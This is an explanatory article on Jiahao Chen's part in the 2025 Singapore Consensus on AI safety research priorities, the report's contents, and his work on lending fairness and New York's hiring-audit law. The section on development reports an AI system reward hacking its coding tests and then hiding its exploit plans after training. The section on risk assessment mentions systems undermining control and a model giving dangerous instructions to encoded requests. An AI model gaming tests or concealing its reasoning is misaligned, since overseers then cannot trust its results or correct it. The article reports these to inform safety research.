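# Jiahao Chen and the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities

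## How the Consensus was written and what is recorded of Chen's part

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a 2025 report on which problems in technical AI safety most need research. It uses "safe AI" to mean AI that is trustworthy, reliable and secure. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks or which developers can adapt to do so. The usual example is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. The report divides research topics into risk assessment, development and control. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the process, which centred on a one-day conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The report came out on 8 May, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's short notice of the release, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), bears the same date.

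Jiahao Chen participated while he was directing work on AI and machine learning for the Office of Technology and Innovation, New York City's central technology agency. The organisers list him as a contributor, and he is a named author of the version posted to the preprint server arXiv in June 2025. He was not on the committee that planned the report or among its five writing coordinators. The public record does not connect him with any particular comment, edit or passage.

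### From a draft to a published text

Singapore's government had run a meeting of this kind once before, and Chen had attended that one too. The first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), in December 2023, gathered 42 delegates for three days to write a report from scratch. The Topos Institute, a research institute that designed the event with the government, describes it in *SCAI* (2024). The delegates started with 170 candidate questions about AI and the global good, cut them to 12 through debate and indicative votes, and produced a 74-page report. For each of the 12, they first laid out their context and assumptions, then worded the question exactly and explained why so much else depended on it, and finally described what progress towards an answer would look like.

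The 2025 conference had more than twice as many people, lasted a third as long, and started from a draft. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, organised it with the support of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. It coincided with ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had brought some 8,500 people to Singapore, which presumably made it easier to get researchers to attend.

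An Expert Planning Committee of eight issued the draft for consultation. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) thanked all eight members: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Tegan Maharaj, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) builds on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. The committee also drew on other research agendas. The participants then commented on the draft in writing and in person.

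The in-person part was short. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) schedules an hour for welcome remarks and a keynote by Bengio, followed by 90 minutes on developing safe systems, an hour of breakout groups, 90 minutes on risk assessment and an hour on control. The working sessions total five hours, which would give a hundred people three minutes each if they spoke one after another, less whatever time the presenters used. The breakout groups probably met in parallel, which would have given people more time to speak, but anyone with detailed objections likely did better to send them in writing.

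The organisers last updated the programme on 24 April, two days before the participants met, and its three main sessions already match the three areas of the published report. The overall structure therefore existed before the meeting, and any influence Chen had on the text in Singapore would have been within the sections.

The Consensus was published twelve days after the conference. That is enough time for writing coordinators to reword, add and cut, but hardly enough to reconsider the fundamentals with a hundred people. In the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers call the result "a living document" and invite further views from researchers.

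### What a name on the list means

Chen's entry on the conference site, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jiahao CHEN* (2025), gives little more than the word "Contributor", the date and his city job title. The author list of the arXiv version adds no detail about his role. It names 86 people in 88 entries, because Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred each appear twice. The eight planners come first, then the coordinators (Stephen Casper, Lee, Sören Mindermann and Wilfred), then everyone else in roughly alphabetical order. Chen is ninth in the alphabetical part, between Duncan Cass-Beggs and Rumman Chowdhury. His place there reflects his surname, so it gives no hint of how much work he did, unlike the order of names in many scientific papers.

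Not everyone who took part in the conference is an author of the arXiv version. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) has 111 entries. Of the first ten people listed, eight are authors and two, Miro Plueckebaum and Abhishek Mishra, are not. The organisers may have asked participants whether they wanted their names on the paper. If so, Chen's authorship is slightly better evidence that he agreed with it than his attendance alone would be, since he must have been willing to put his name to all of it. But this is conjecture, and people do sign long collective texts while disliking parts of them.

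Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part in an individual capacity. The report presents "points of broad consensus" and attributes no passage to any person. Similarly, in the Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023), the organisers of the first conference describe the 12 questions as a collective product that does "not necessarily represent the views of individual participants".

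This process makes it hard to identify any one person's contributions to the text. A draft that goes to a hundred readers and is designed to keep what they broadly agree on will tend to lose opinions that only one of them holds, which are the ones that could have identified Chen's contributions. Comparing the consultation draft with the published report would show what the participants changed as a group, but identifying Chen's contributions would require the comments themselves or his own account of them.

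The listing also does not show that Chen agreed with every line. Broad consensus is weaker than unanimity, so a contributor could have argued against a priority, lost, and stayed on the list. Chen may instead have read the draft, found it sound, and said almost nothing.

There is no sign that New York City endorsed the Consensus. The individual-capacity rule suggests that Chen was not there as a city delegate, although the organisers printed his city title beside his name. At another event, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Young Professionals Briefing*, two months into the job, he opened by saying that he was there in a personal capacity and that his views were not necessarily the city's. The *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), published later by his agency, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation, mentions conversations with "international government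 bodies" about AI governance, but not the Singapore conference. This omission is only weak evidence that the city was not involved, since the report names no staff and keeps to the city's own plan.

### Why a city official was there

Chen's earlier career explains the invitation better than his public office does. The Singapore Conference on AI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), his profile for the first conference, lists him as the owner of Responsible AI LLC, his consultancy. He started working for the city in mid-January 2024, about six weeks after that conference, according to City & State's *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?*. The city had offered him the job before a hiring freeze in October 2023, so he may well have had it arranged when he first went to Singapore. Teo's ministry backed both conferences. Since Chen had first attended as a private consultant,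 he was probably there as a city official the second time because of what he knew about managing the risks of AI systems.

Chen had learned most of that in banks. He was a research scientist at MIT, where he co-founded and led a laboratory for the programming language Julia, and he left for the bank Capital One in 2017, at the height of the excitement over deep learning. The first models he put into production there used logistic regression and naïve Bayes, decades-old statistical methods he had taught at MIT. His profile for the 2023 conference describes this as feeling like a "bait and switch". The bank used these methods because regulation required its models to behave in ways people could understand, and required the bank to prove them non-discriminatory before using them. Both requirements were hard to meet with the newest neural networks.

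Chen has specialized in that difficulty. He started a group for responsible machine learning at Capital One, then became a director in JPMorgan's AI research department, where he worked on new techniques for reviewing compliance with fair-lending law and for managing the risks of machine-learning models. He left in 2021 and co-founded a startup that dealt with similar risks in systems for employment decisions. In May 2023, *AI Auditing with Jiahao Chen*, a podcast notice from the auditing company BABL AI, introduced him as an "AI auditor and consultant" (Recker, 2023). Much of that work is third-party auditing, in which someone other than an AI system's developer or user examines it. An outside auditor may run tests similar to those of a bank's own compliance reviewers, but depends on the developer or user for access to the system.

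City & State reported that Chen's duties as director in the city job included helping agencies to use AI responsibly, advising them on its governance and acting as an expert on citywide policy. He was also to manage the AI Action Plan, a list of 37 measures that the city had published in October 2023. He told the audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had applied because policymakers felt they had to do something about AI but did not necessarily know what. By October 2025 the Office of Technology and Innovation had drafted a taxonomy of AI risks, a risk assessment policy, and processes for reviewing and monitoring risk, and had piloted them on several agency projects. Chen's part in that drafting is not recorded either, though he worked in that office and the subject was his field.

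Most of the other participants in Singapore did different work from Chen. The first ten names on the participant list include two OpenAI employees, one of them the company's head of safety systems, and the lead of safe AI at Shanghai AI Lab. Others held research posts at Tsinghua University, MIT and Oxford. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Agnes Delaborde heads the department that evaluates AI and cybersecurity at the French laboratory LNE, part of the country's national institute for AI evaluation and security. These people build advanced models, study them or test them for governments. Chen's employer mostly bought and used AI, and its agencies had to decide whether a given tool was fit for a given public service. His banking work also concerned systems that make decisions about particular people, such as who gets a loan. A legal standard already exists for those decisions,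 and the problem is to show that a model meets it.

This makes it reasonable to guess that Chen pressed for audits, say, or for attention to discrimination, but other contributors also cared about tests on real systems. Delaborde does such evaluation professionally. Chowdhury, who is next to Chen in the author list, works at Humane Intelligence, which in 2024 had partnered with Singapore on a red-teaming exercise (an organised attempt to make AI systems misbehave) across several Asian-Pacific languages and cultures. A sentence in the report that seems to reflect Chen's views could have come from either of them, or from the draft before any of the three had read it.

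No public statement by Chen about the 2025 conference has turned up, nor has any record of the position he has held since Zohran Mamdani succeeded Eric Adams as mayor. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* covers the city's later appointments of Lisa Gelobter as head of the Office of Technology and Innovation and Rashida Richardson as a senior adviser on technology, but doesn't mention Chen. The report's next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), doesn't list him as a contributor.

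## What the document says about risk assessment, development and control

The Singapore Consensus follows a safety engineering idea called defence in depth, which means putting several layers of protection between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues took the idea from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which illustrates it with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail some of the time, but together they greatly reduce infections. In a November update to the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe four layers for AI. Developers train a model to avoid harmful behaviour, add filters when they build it into a product, and watch for misuse after release. The fourth layer is society's ability to cope with any harm these measures fail to prevent.

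Layers of safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the probability is still one in ten, which is worse than one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

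Only two of the three areas in the Consensus, development and control, are protective layers in this sense. Developers design a system to behave well (development), then watch and correct it afterwards (control). The third area, risk assessment, only measures how dangerous the system is and whether the other two have worked, and developers use the result to decide how much protection to apply. A test that misses a dangerous capability could therefore leave both layers too weak at once, the kind of shared failure that worries Dung and Mai.

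### Risk assessment

Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. Regulations and company commitments already tie decisions about releasing a model to this assessment, often through risk thresholds, levels of risk that require specific action. On this point, Bengio and colleagues cite *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), whose first author also contributed in Singapore. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, which sets how probable and how severe a harm it will accept. Because it can't measure the risk directly, it picks a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Once the score reaches a set level, the developer has to apply safeguards. In the Consensus's example, a developer might consider the risk unacceptable if a system could substantially help malicious users carry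 out cyberattacks.

Much of the report's first area concerns how tests can mislead. Section 1.1 covers audit techniques and benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing systems). Benchmarks don't capture real-world complexity, and small choices in experimental design can change the result. For example, different evaluations of the "values" of AI systems produce very different answers. Bengio and colleagues want test protocols that different organisations can share, and test material that stays secret so that developers can't tune their models to it.

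The Singapore Consensus uses "audit" loosely here, mostly for testing a system for harmful behaviour, and its glossary has no entry for the word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures. Under that definition, an auditor could fault a company for its record-keeping without running its model.

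Section 1.5, on metrology (the science of measurement), describes three kinds of fault in current tests. A test lacks internal validity if it measures test-taking tricks instead of real ability, external validity if its results don't carry over to actual use, and construct validity if it doesn't capture the abstract concept it is supposed to measure, such as deception. Quantitative methods from insurance work well for losses that have a price, but less well for harms from several interacting risks.

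Better measurement would also let developers keep smaller safety margins. Suppose a developer has to add safeguards once a model's true score on a hacking test reaches 60, and the test can be wrong by up to 15 points. The developer must then act at a measured score of 45. With a test accurate to within 5 points, it could wait until 55. Developers would still need some margin even with a perfect test, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

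Section 1.6 distinguishes a system's dangerous capabilities from its propensity to use them. A model might contain a good deal of knowledge about pathogens but almost never use it harmfully, so an assessor needs to measure both. Tests can show that a capability exists but can't easily show that it's absent. People discovered only after one system's release that it gave dangerous instructions when users encoded their requests in an unusual way. Bengio and colleagues accept that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and they ask for more efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed ones.

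In section 1.7, loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. People might hand over control gradually, or a system might actively undermine the measures meant to restrain it. In 2025 there was broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough for this, but some experts thought it implausible within the next several years and others thought it likely. In response, the Singapore Consensus calls for numbers, such as estimates of how often a proposed control method would succeed. By the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing.

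Laboratory tests also reveal little about what happens once millions of people use a system. Section 1.2 covers these wider effects, which field tests study in areas such as work, inequality, privacy, mental health and education. An uplift study, for example, compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers can start small and widen a test gradually, as in drug trials. For harms that have not happened yet, Bengio and colleagues recommend methods from fields such as nuclear safety and aircraft control, including scenario planning and structured ways of collecting expert judgement. Their reason is what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma: early action may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. An assessor can combine the different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument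 that a system is acceptably safe.

Section 1.4, on system safety, covers the organisation around a model and whether protections keep working despite human error, insider threats or a broken component. If an engineer notices something alarming and the company has no channel for reporting it to senior management, the risk is higher than any test of the model would suggest.

### Why outside auditors need access, and what they have to hide

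Third-party audits would independently check a developer's risk assessment, but they require access to things the developer has good reason to protect. Section 1.3 therefore calls for secure evaluation infrastructure, meaning software, hardware and procedures that let an outsider test a system thoroughly without being able to steal it.

The document cites *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), which uses set notation to describe the conflict between privacy and external evaluation. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Evaluators also have information they want to keep private, P_E, and the owner may require information from them, R_M. The problem is mutual when P_M ∩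 R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, since training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars. An evaluator can run stronger tests if it can inspect the weights and other internals, and it may want a version without safeguards to see the most the model can do. It also needs to know which version it is testing, because the developer could submit one and sell another. The evaluator has to hide its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train the model on them and make the next result worthless.

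Bengio and colleagues describe the ideal evaluation as double-blind, meaning that the evaluator can't directly access the system's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. The evaluator could in principle still inspect a model's internals by running an analysis on the weights without being able to read or copy them. Parts of the problem look easy. For example, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let an evaluator check that the public gets the version it tested while revealing nothing about the design. The Consensus leaves open the harder questions of how much access each kind of evaluation needs and how to make audit results affect a company's decisions.

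### Development: building the right system and building it right

The second area follows the classic safety engineering order of specification, validation, design and verification. A specification precisely defines the behaviour a developer wants. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"), while verification checks that the system meets the specification ("did I build the system right?"). Both questions appear in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), two of whom later sat on the committee that planned the Consensus. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt forever, which passes verification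 but fails validation.

The report describes reward hacking as the main problem in specification. One AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it learned to hide its plans instead.

A basic difficulty in validation is that people want different things. Bengio and colleagues call disagreement about how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" and look for procedures that people would accept despite disagreeing, as they accept voting. They suggest drawing on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual preferences into one group decision.

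Design, the longest part of the area, includes the problem of how to build useful systems that lack some dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues distinguish autonomy, generality and intelligence in a given domain, and argue that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Researchers could try to leave out or limit one of the three, for instance by removing risky knowledge from an otherwise general model.

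Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. In theory, it gives a complete guarantee as long as its assumptions hold, but the methods available in 2025 could not provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models. The Singapore Consensus suggests applying them first to easier targets, such as code that an AI system has written or the software that contains the system. A proof also does not help if the specification is bad, as the vacuum cleaner example shows.

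### Control, assurance and a filter that changes area

The glossary defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. Assurance is the "broader process of determining if a system performs as intended", and it requires specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. Assurance gives people grounds for trusting a system, while control lets them act on its behaviour. For example, being able to shut down a misbehaving chatbot gives an operator some control over it, but no assurance that it will perform as intended in future.

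The third area starts with monitoring individual systems, which includes watching for misuse, checking a model's inputs and outputs, and maintaining working off-switches and human overrides. A separate part deals with very capable systems that might resist correction. Bengio and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. This suggests that unaided humans would struggle to supervise such systems, and much of the proposed research would let weaker overseers, human or machine, supervise stronger systems. Bengio and colleagues also suggest combining several methods and estimating the probability that the combination succeeds. This would address Dung and Mai's worry about shared failures if the estimate accounted for correlation between the methods' failures.

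Ecosystem monitoring covers all AI systems rather than a single one. It includes tracing how people use AI, identifying AI-generated content, tracking where models came from and logging what AI agents do. Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harms that aren't prevented. It has only one paragraph in the 2025 edition but becomes a fourth area in the 2026 edition.

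The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as "the system". An external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons before they reach a language model belongs to development (Area 2) if the system includes both model and filter, because the filter is then part of the design. If the system is the model alone, the filter belongs to control (Area 3), because operators add it afterwards to keep the model's behaviour within bounds.

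The caption to the report's first figure uses this example but assigns the filter to Area 2 in the first case and Area 1 in the second. These should be Areas 3 and 2, since Area 1 is risk assessment and a filter does not assess risk. The same caption numbers the areas correctly in its opening sentences, so this is almost certainly a slip and may be left over from an earlier numbering. The passage on safety cases also has a wrong cross-reference. It cites section 1.6 for the interaction between a system and the outside world, but section 1.4 covers that topic.

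The Singapore Consensus doesn't make it entirely clear whether content filters belong under development or control. Its glossary lists them among the possible components of an AI system, which favours development, but its chapter on control gives the example of a company screening its chatbot's replies with a classifier. The answer affects what a developer has to verify. If the filter is part of the system, the developer can test it together with the model; otherwise, the model has to meet its specification without the filter.

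### What competitors might share

Bengio and colleagues mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest", research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information and standards. A crash hurts the whole industry, and a serious AI incident might too. Their examples include risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and warnings that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. They make an exception for methods of drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, which could be sensitive to share.

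The aircraft comparison is weaker for states, which may see AI as a source of military advantage. The Consensus relies here on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). They give a closer precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. They also warn that joint research might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create an opening for sabotage.

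On these grounds, Bucknall and colleagues judge verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. "Verification" here mostly means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as a claim that a country is keeping to an agreement, which is broader than the glossary's sense. The Consensus cites their paper in support of cooperation on verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, but doesn't mention that the paper puts evaluations in the harder group. The citation isn't wrong, because they add that rivals shouldn't avoid the harder areas, but it makes sharing evaluations look easier than they found it.

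### Scope and ranking

The report focuses on general-purpose AI, including agents that can plan and act on their own. A model built only to score loan applications is therefore outside its main subject, no matter how much harm it might do. The report covers only technical research, not research on AI policy, although its passages on escalating concerns within a company and on adapting institutions are close to policy. Bengio and colleagues call technical solutions for general-purpose AI "necessary but not sufficient" for safety overall.

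Despite its title, the 2025 report doesn't rank its priorities. The conference organisers described their goal as "identifying and prioritising" research areas, and *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas". The report selects topics, explains why they matter, and usually ends each with "frontiers" for future work. It calls some topics key, or important and open. But it contains no scores, order or budget, so a funder with money for one project would not learn from it whether to choose metrology or off-switches.

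O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) name the Consensus among several good overviews that don't explicitly rank research areas, and they try to provide a ranking in *Expert Survey*. They asked experts to rate 105 areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could buy in two years, and multiplied the two average scores. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of a possible 25, but only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and they rated about five areas each on average. The hundred people in Singapore could probably have produced a more reliable ranking, but they would have had to agree on which areas to rank lowest.

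## What Chen had written on fair lending and auditing

Chen began publishing on how to test automated decisions in 2018, as a bank researcher, and continued as an auditor. In his comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), rules proposed by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), he lists earlier jobs at MIT, Capital One and JPMorgan. The 2018 and 2021 papers list the two banks as Chen's employers, so they are by the same person. A 2019 paper lists no employer, but it cites the 2018 paper and addresses a problem that Chen had described there as neglected.

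### Measuring discrimination without knowing anyone's race

Chen (2018), in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, described the US lending rules as they stood when he was at Capital One. Lenders had to show that they did not discriminate based on a protected class, such as race or sex. Discrimination could mean disparate treatment, which is deliberately treating people differently because of, for example, their race, or disparate impact, where a policy that doesn't mention race still puts one group at a disadvantage. A credit model that uses zip codes can have a disparate impact because zip code correlates strongly with race in the US. In 2018, lawyers disagreed about whether disparate impact counted under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the federal consumer finance regulator had signalled that it might limit such claims. The law may well have changed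 since.

Lenders often couldn't compare approval rates by race because credit card and car loan companies could not require applicants to state their race, although they could ask for it on a voluntary basis for compliance purposes. Regulators therefore used proxy models, which estimate race from information that lenders do have. One such model, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census figures on how common each surname is within each race and where people of each race live. It assumes that surname and address are independent once race is known, and uses Bayes's rule to combine the figures into a probability that an applicant belongs to each group.

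Regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car loan company, but several studies found that BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities, and nobody knew why. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem largely to how reviewers used the probabilities of race that BISG produced.

Their first example has two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b, so the demographic disparity (the difference between the two rates) is 40 percentage points.

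A reviewer who doesn't know anyone's race might assign each person the more likely race for their neighbourhood. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as a and everyone in the poor one as b. Group a's approval rate appears to be 100% and group b's 0%, a disparity of 100 points. The reviewer has counted 30 approved members of group b as a, and 30 rejected members of group a as b. These errors don't cancel out, because the neighbourhood determines both the guess and who gets a loan.

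Chen and colleagues proposed weighting people by probability instead. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b, and the reverse holds in the poor one. Group a then has 100 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 100 members, of whom 70 got loans, and group b has 100 members, of whom 30 did. This gives the correct disparity of 40 points. (The printed formula contains a slip. It uses the probability of belonging to group a for both groups, which would make every disparity zero. Each group's average should use the probability of belonging to that group.)

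Weighting is also wrong in some cases. In the second example, the lender favours group b within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group b and 70% of group a in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group b and 20% of group a in the poor one. Group b still has a lower approval rate overall, because more of its members live in the poor neighbourhood.

| Method | Disparity in the first example | Disparity in the second example |
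|---|---|---|
| True race | 70% − 30% = 40 points | 55% − 45% = 10 points |
| Likelier race | 100% − 0% = 100 points | 73% − 27% = 46 points |
| Weighting by probability | 70% − 30% = 40 points | 59.2% − 40.8% = 18.4 points |

Weighting overstates the disparity here because it treats everyone in a neighbourhood as having the same chance of approval, so it misses group b's advantage over its neighbours. If the lender favoured group a within each neighbourhood, weighting would understate the disparity.

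Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their own race. The public data omits surnames, so the proxy model used only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Assigning a race overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Weighting gives too low a figure when lenders approve white applicants more often than their black or Hispanic neighbours, as they did in the tracts where most people lived.

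Requiring more certainty before assigning a race made the overstatement worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out as unclassifiable from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the assignment method could be wrong in either direction.

Weighting has the advantage of only one source of error. A reviewer who knows whether neighbours of different races fare differently can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. But this is hard to know beforehand, since much of the purpose of a discrimination review is to find out how lenders treat similar people of different races.

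### Explaining a decision

When Chen wrote in 2018, a lender that refused someone credit because of a credit report also had to give specific reasons. About 5% of Americans had errors in their reports that hurt their creditworthiness, and these reasons could help them find and correct a mistake.

Software can generate reasons for a complex model's decisions, often by ranking the inputs that mattered most. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, reviewed such methods at JPMorgan. One of their objections is that researchers have no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. The usual measure, fidelity, is how closely a simpler stand-in model reproduces the original's outputs, but it covers all possible inputs, including combinations no real applicant could have, such as an age of 20 and 40 years of credit history.

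This also makes explanations easy to manipulate. A developer can get almost any ranking of reasons by changing how a model behaves on impossible inputs, without changing its decisions about real applicants. A lender could use this to make a discriminatory model appear to rely mainly on income.

Finally, detailed explanations can expose a confidential model. Someone who queries it repeatedly can work out where it draws the line between approval and refusal. Customers of Chase, part of the bank where Chen and Storchan worked, discovered its "5/24 rule" just by comparing which applications it accepted. (The bank generally refuses new cards to people who have opened five or more in the past 24 months.)

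Chen and Storchan concluded that companies should choose an explanation method for each audience and purpose. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it doesn't give a regulator a general standard to enforce.

### Auditing hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audits report impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

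Chen commented on the draft rules in October 2022 and again in January 2023, as the owner of a consultancy that sold such audits. In the second comment, Chen (2023) wrote that a strict ban on auditors with a "financial interest" in their client might exclude anyone the client pays, leaving auditors like him with no business. He was more worried about auditors who meet the definition but are "independent in name only". A contract can limit which tests they run, require the client's approval before publication or put the whole audit under attorney-client privilege. The client can then publish the flattering results and suppress the rest. In his October comment, he had recommended that the city invest in its own auditors, who, like financial regulators, could check whether the private audits themselves needed auditing.

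A tool can also pass a bias audit while being useless. Chen gave the example of an employer who hires by coin toss, which favours no group but has nothing to do with whether anyone can do the job. He wanted audits to test whether a tool's data contains enough information for useful decisions. In the October comment he put this in terms of construct validity, since no tool measures "employability" itself, only a score that is supposed to stand for it.

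His point about small samples came from the city's own worked example, in which a tool selected 7 of 17 women in the Native American or Alaska Native category. That rate of 41% gave an impact ratio of 0.789, so the most-selected group's rate was about 52%. If the tool had selected one more of the 17, the rate would have been 47% and the ratio about 0.90, turning a warning into a comfortable pass. Small groups also create a privacy problem. If an audit reports that an employer did not hire the only applicant in a category, anyone who knows that applicant learns the result.

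Chen proposed requiring tests of statistical significance or letting auditors omit very rare categories. Either change could miss a large disparity in a small group. If the top group's true rate is 52%, a conventional test at the 5% level would flag the tool only if it selected four or fewer of the 17, less than half that rate. Omitting the group would hide even a gap that large. Parity, the auditing startup Chen had co-founded, warned in its own comment that people in rare combinations of categories often face the most prejudice.

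### What happened to the hiring law

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to CIO Dive, the agency said comments at a January hearing led to changes in the final rule. Chen may have contributed to the changes, but others had raised many of the same points.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. It applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions.

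Chen had asked for a broader definition of the tools, but mainly to cover any data-driven method, even one done by hand. The New York Civil Liberties Union came closer to predicting the problem. In its 2022 comment to DCWP, it pointed out that an employer could avoid the law by using two tools and giving them equal weight.

Chen's warnings about the quality of audits have held up better. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found problems with missing demographic data and the use of test data. They showed that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once missing data is accounted for. Chen had written in 2022 that people who decline to state their race or disability are not a random sample, because they tend to have the most to fear from disclosure.

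In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. This supports Chen's recommendation that the city build its own expertise, though he wanted that expertise mainly for checking audits, and the bigger difficulty was finding employers that should have had an audit.

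The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the agency had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

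### Buying AI for a city

In his 2024 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chen said that research on AI governance almost always assumes that a technology company is checking a system it built. But governments mostly buy their systems, and vendors rarely let customers look inside them. The buyer has to rely on the vendor's assurances and on a contract that lets it sue if those assurances prove false.

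He also warned about reusing a system for a new purpose. His example was a music recommender that a city connects to its information line to suggest which benefits people should apply for. A system that recommends songs well might still recommend benefits badly, and the data people gave for one purpose may not be appropriate for the other. He said investigators in Singapore had used Covid contact-tracing data to look into crimes.

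Chen's third concern was that the need for checking grows with the number of answers a system produces. New York has to offer services in ten languages besides English, and officials can't tell whether a translation is right if they don't speak the language. He mentioned a Welsh road sign on which the authorities had printed a translator's out-of-office reply. If AI multiplies the number of translations, the city needs a way to check them at the same rate, and this checking will take up some of the labour AI saves.

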